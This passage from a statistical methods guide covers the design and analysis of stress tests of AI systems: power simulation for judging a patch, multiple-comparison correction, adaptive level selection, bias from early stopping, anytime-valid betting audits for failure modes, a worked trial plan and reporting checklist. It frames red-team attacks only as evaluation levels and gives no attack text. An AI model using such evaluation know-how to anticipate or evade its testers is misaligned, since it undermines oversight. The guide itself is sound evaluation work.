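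A formula like this covers one comparison of two averages. Once the analysis is a regression with crossed scenarios, it is easier to simulate the whole experiment. Chandrahas includes a simulation for two models in the *evalci* library, with one parameter for the share of items whose results the two models have in common, and calls that parameter indicative only. For a stress curve, the evaluator has to write a short program that does the following:

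1. Fix the analysis. Here it is a logistic regression of both versions on all five levels, with standard errors clustered by scenario, and the test is whether the patch coefficient s differs from zero.
2. Choose the true values. The curve and the variation between scenarios come from the pilot. The effect should be the smallest one that matters, say s = −0.4, which cuts the odds of failure by a third. The patch probably helps more in some scenarios than in others, so let its effect vary with a standard deviation of 0.5.
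3. Draw a random difficulty and a random patch effect for each scenario.
4. Calculate the failure probability of every trial from these values and draw a 0 or 1. If the judge is imperfect, flip some results according to its error rates.
5. Run the planned analysis on this invented data set and record whether it detects the patch.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a thousand times. The share of detections is the power, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points if the power is 80%.
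7. Repeat everything with no patch effect in any scenario. The analysis should now "detect" the patch about 5% of the time. If it does so 10% of the time, its standard errors are too small, which is a real danger with 20 clusters.
8. Change the design and start again.

A normal approximation gives rough estimates of power. With 1,000 trials per version and both versions tested on the same scenarios, power is about 65% with 20 scenarios repeated ten times at each level, 75% with 40 scenarios repeated five times, and 82% with 100 scenarios repeated twice. If each version were tested on a different set of 20 scenarios, power would be only 10% to 15%. The simulation is still worth running because the approximation is least reliable when failures are rare and there are few clusters.

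The evaluator should also count the planned tests. Testing a useless patch separately at five levels gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Holm's procedure corrects for this by requiring the smallest of the five p-values to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on. Chandrahas applied it to all 36 pairwise comparisons among nine language models on a knowledge test of about 14,000 questions. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. One overall test of s, chosen in advance, avoids most of this false-alarm problem.

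### Choosing levels as the results come in

The best levels depend on the unknown curve, so the evaluator can choose them while learning the curve from the results. The simplest scheme is the *up-and-down* method, which lowers the next trial by one level after a failure and raises it by one level after a pass. The trials therefore gather around the level with a 50% failure rate.

To gather the trials around the 10% level instead, the evaluator still goes down after every failure but goes up after only one in nine passes, chosen at random. Steps down and steps up are then equally common at a level where 10% of trials fail. On the constructed curve, this rule would eventually put 39% of the trials at level 2, about a quarter each at levels 1 and 3, and 6% each at levels 0 and 4. It would estimate the 10% level as precisely as the even spread with about a fifth fewer trials. However, the slope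 estimate would be less precise (a standard error of 0.13 instead of 0.10 for 1,000 trials), and level 0 would get very few trials.

A Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution for a and b, and next tests the level that should most reduce uncertainty about the target. Atkinson and Woods describe the general cycle: guess the parameters, run one or a few trials of the best design for that guess, re-estimate, and repeat until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. A prior is nearly essential at the start, because a few trials often give no finite slope estimate.

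Both methods need a score before the next trial can start, so they suit automatic scoring better than human reading. Each trial should use a new scenario. The ordinary likelihood still applies because the choice of level depends only on earlier results, but the raw failure rate at each level can be somewhat biased. If chance produces early failures at a level, the method may run too few further trials there to correct the estimate. If the assumed curve is wrong, the method will concentrate trials at the wrong levels. Spreading about a fifth of the trials across all levels, regardless of earlier results, helps protect against this.

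### Stopping early

Testers often stop at the first failure. If it occurs on trial n, the obvious estimate of the failure probability is 1/n, but this is much too high on average. When the true probability is 1%, the average of 1/n is 4.7%, because an occasional very early failure gives a very high estimate.

Stopping on a failure distorts the ordinary exact interval less than it distorts the estimated failure rate. For one failure in 100 planned trials, the ordinary interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. If the evaluator stopped at trial 100 because it failed, the correct interval is 0.03% to 3.7%, so the ordinary one is only too cautious at the upper end. An evaluator who wants to stop on failures should wait for several of them. If testing stops at the fifth failure, 4/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, where n is the total number of trials.

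Stopping when the result looks good is much worse. Suppose a developer needs 299 trials without a failure to support a limit of 1%, and the true failure probability is exactly 1%. If the developer starts again after every failed attempt, with changes that don't affect the failure probability, the chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is 40%. Similarly, a test at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of about 14% if the evaluator looks at the data five times and stops at the first significant result, and a false alarm is certain if the number of looks is unlimited.

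### Audits that allow any stopping rule

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) offer a method for auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results and stop whenever they like. Such an audit can test the claim that the system has no *failure mode*, meaning a group of inputs that makes up more than a minimum share of use and on which the system scores below a set limit. The audit can't estimate an average failure rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for hard cases.

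The test works by betting, like the bound on unknown failure modes from Li and colleagues. Suppose the customer-service assistant's developer claims that no group of requests has a failure probability above 10%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, doubles it after each failure and multiplies it by 8/9 after each pass. If the failure probability is exactly 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. As with the earlier bound, a stake of 20 rejects the claim with 95% confidence, whatever the auditor tests and whenever they stop. At level 4, where 35% of requests fail, the stake would reach 20 after about 20 trials on average. At level 3, it would take over 150 because the failure rate, 17%, is closer to 10%. Each bet needs a freshly drawn scenario, because repeating one that has already failed would mean betting on a known result.

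The basic bet assumes that the weak group has a particular failure rate and that the auditor has already found the group. Zhou and colleagues improve the bet by estimating the rate from earlier results and by spreading the stake over many possible starting times, so that less of it is lost while the auditor is still searching.

The tests used simulated weaknesses in answers to science questions and a language model that extracts social information from clinical notes. The clinical model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories, against a limit of 83%. An automatic auditor, which retrained a predictor of the model's accuracy after every label, learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The version with both improvements detected the problem most often and with the fewest labels, apart from an auditor told in advance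 where the weaknesses were. On the science questions, an auditor with perfect knowledge of the weak group needed only 15 to 25 cases.

Passing an audit is harder to interpret than failing one. Zhou and colleagues treat a pass as evidence against a second claim, that this auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases. They prove that no valid test of that claim has any real power before the budget is used up. Auditors who sampled evenly over known groups often passed systems that did have a weakness. Those results were correct about the audits, but a reader could easily take them to mean that the systems were robust. An auditor can certify that a system has no weakness only if the auditor is guaranteed to eventually find any that exists, and even then only in the limit of a large budget.

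I think it makes sense to run a stress test as two separate experiments. A fixed random sample estimates the curve, and an adaptive audit searches for scenarios where the curve greatly underestimates the failure rate. Adding the audit's cases to the regression would raise the estimated failure rate at every level by an unknown amount.

### A worked plan

Suppose the evaluator can repeat the constructed experiment with the same resources, 1,000 trials and 100 scenarios, and mainly wants the failure rate under mild stress, with the 10% level as a second target. The evaluator first runs a pilot of 100 additional trials, on ten scenarios not used in the main experiment, to check the scoring and the rough position of the curve. The main experiment then runs all 100 scenarios at every level, in random order and in fresh runs of a frozen version of the AI system. Each stress level uses six wordings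 of the stress message, and the control has no stress message.

| Level | Repeats per scenario | Trials | Expected failures | Standard error of the rate | Standard error in the original design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 | 300 | 0 or 1 | – | not tested |
| 0 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 5 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 7 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
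| 3 | 1 | 100 | 17 | 3.7 points | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 35 | 4.8 points | 6.5 points |

The last two columns assume a correlation of 0.3 within scenarios and leave out differences between wordings. The new plan is more precise at every level, even where it has half as many trials, because it has five times as many scenarios per level. The standard error of the slope falls from 0.20, with separate scenarios for each level, to about 0.12. The standard error of the 10% level is 0.20 to 0.26, about the same as before, even though 300 trials now go to the control.

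If the control has no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.0% assuming independent repeats, and 3.0% however strongly the repeats are correlated. To show a rate below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 control scenarios, regardless of how the stressed levels are arranged.

The same plan would be poor for judging the patch. If the developer ran it on both versions, it would detect a one-third cut in the odds of failure only 58% of the time. Dropping the control and levels 0 and 1, and repeating each scenario twice at level 2 and four times at levels 3 and 4, would raise that to about 95% with the same number of trials, but the developer would learn almost nothing about mild stress.

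### What to report

Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beside every score, along with the numbers of questions and clusters, and for two models the paired difference and the correlation between their scores. A stress curve needs more than that. Someone who wants to check the result or compare it with another should find the following in the report:

- the target quantity, the planned analysis and the smallest effect that mattered, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them
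- the exact version and settings of the system, its tools and safeguards, and the dates of testing
- the full text of every stress level and wording, who wrote them, and how the evaluator established their order
- the source of the scenarios, and the population of tasks they represent
- the definition of a trial, including the attacker's allowance of turns and attempts, and what carried over between trials
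- the definition of a failure, and the judge's error rates at each level with the number of human labels behind them
- trials, failures, scenarios and wordings at each level, plus every crashed or excluded run with the reason
- the failure count for each scenario at each level, without which nobody else can estimate the clustering
- the link function, the treatment of clusters, and both coefficients with their standard errors and covariance, which a reader needs to calculate an interval at any other level
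- the fit at each level, and the results under at least one other link
- the stopping rule, the number of times anyone looked at the results before the end, and the number of comparisons made
- a clear mark on every figure that lies outside the tested levels
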